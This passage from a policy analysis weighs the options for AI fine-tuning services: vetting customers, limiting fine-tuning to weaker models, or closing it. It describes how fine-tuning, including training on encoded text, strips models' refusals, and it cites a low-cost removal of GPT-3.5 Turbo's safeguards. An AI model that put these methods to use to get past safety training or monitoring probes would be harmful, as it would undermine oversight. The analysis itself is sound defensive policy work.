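Vetting can also make the checks fairer. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) describes a customer whose training data Microsoft blocked for violent content, although the customer needed those examples to build a classifier. Microsoft had already approved the organisation to change the content filters on its deployed models, but that approval didn't cover the training checks. A provider that knows who its customers are and what they are building could set different limits for such cases.

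Some of the customers who do the most useful work need a capable model with few restrictions. Thinking Machines proposes giving vetted security teams early access to fine-tuning, and notes that the winners of the US government's AI Cyber Challenge had fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. A general ban on fine-tuning would stop such work on the strongest commercial models.

Vetting favours established companies over students, independent researchers and start-ups. It also can't rule out a stolen account or a malicious employee, or stop a trusted customer from weakening a model's refusals by accident. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) summarises research in which harmless examples containing lists or mathematical formats weakened safety most, yet the 138 harmless fine-tunes described in the previous section mostly kept their refusals after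 training on school mathematics. Because these results are inconsistent, a provider can't tell from the type of data whether a job will weaken refusals, so it should test the finished model even when it trusts the customer.

A waiting period or a cut-off date doesn't vet customers for good intentions. OpenAI's July rule kept the customers who were still using their models, and Microsoft's March deadline kept those who had signed up in time.

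### Fine-tuning limited to weaker models

The evidence on capability loss is most relevant to this option. A weaker model starts with less ability and usually loses more of it when working in encoded text, so an attacker gets a less capable model for both reasons.

The second of these protections can disappear quickly. On graduate-level science questions, Qwen3 8B fell to the level of guessing, but the next size up lost only 26% after correction for guessing, and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost less than 8% in the study's main result. A provider that offers "small models only" and replaces them every year will eventually offer one that works well in encoded text, without changing its policy. The provider should therefore set the limit as a maximum score after encoded fine-tuning and test each new model against it.

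The capability loss that would make a strong model safe to offer depends on the task. The Inkling model card includes scores for Claude Fable 5, a leading closed model in July 2026. To match the best open-weight model listed, Fable 5 would have to lose only 1.6% of its score on GPQA Diamond, but 22% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of work on real software. A 5% loss would eliminate its lead on science questions but leave most of its lead in programming. The small gap on GPQA Diamond may partly reflect how close the top models are to a perfect score. That is another reason to use harder tests for this decision.

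Many customers would lose little under this option. Google Cloud recommends supervised fine-tuning for tasks whose output isn't complex, such as classification, extracting names from text and simple summaries. Small models often do these tasks well. According to Microsoft, Docusign used fine-tuned models in its document system to cut the cost per document by more than half and double the speed. A company with those aims would usually prefer a small model.

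Customers with harder tasks can be left without a replacement when a model they have fine-tuned is shut down. One customer, who was running a commercial service on fine-tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, posted the question *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* on Google's developer forum. Google had scheduled Gemini 2.5 Pro for shutdown in June 2026, and no Gemini 3 model could be fine-tuned at the time of the post.

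### No fine-tuning

Of the four options, only closing the service stops encoded fine-tuning of the provider's models altogether, unless someone steals the weights. The benefit could be considerable. In a policy brief from Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, researchers report that they removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through the public service with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. They argue that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones, even though customers never see the weights.

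OpenAI's argument that customers no longer need fine-tuning is partly right. *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) promoted the service with the example of Cosine, a company whose fine-tuned model had set a record of 43.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Two years later, the Inkling model card reports a score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 on the same test. A customer who wants the most accurate programming assistant may now do best with a general model and a good prompt.

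But accuracy isn't the only reason to fine-tune. Brown (2026), in *Mastering Model Adaptation*, mentions companies that need every answer in a house style or an unusual data format. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a customer who uses GPT-4.1 to create characters said that prompts and retrieved documents weren't enough to keep a personality consistent. Customers also lose what they have already spent when a provider stops offering fine-tuning. One in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* asked whether the money spent on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted.

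In *One Year of Tinker* (2026), Thinking Machines argues that demand for fine-tuning has been low because no platform was reliable, fast and cheap enough, not because fine-tuning has little value. Thinking Machines sells such a platform, so it has a commercial interest in this explanation, but the customers above do describe needs that a better general model may not meet.

Critics of closing access to fine-tuning can also object that attackers would still have two other routes. A strong model can follow a code given only in the prompt, with a small loss of capability on exam questions. Anyone with the right hardware can also fine-tune an open-weight model without a provider checking the data.

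The objection is weaker for prompts than it looks. Without fine-tuning, the attacker still has to get past the safety training in every conversation, and can use only codes the model can learn from a prompt. The provider can also monitor prompts with a probe whose readings haven't been altered by any customer's training. The provider needs this monitoring whether or not it sells fine-tuning, so building a monitor that can handle codes is still useful if it later closes the fine-tuning service.

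The argument from open-weight models is stronger, but it holds only up to the ability of the best downloadable model. Closing fine-tuning on a model below that level inconveniences honest customers and barely hinders attackers. Closing it on a more capable model denies attackers something they can't get elsewhere, for as long as that model stays ahead. Open-weight models trail by roughly four to seven months, so a provider could keep fine-tuning of its newest model closed or limited to vetted customers for that period, then open it more widely once a downloadable model matches it on the dangerous tasks. The provider would still need its absolute limit on risk.
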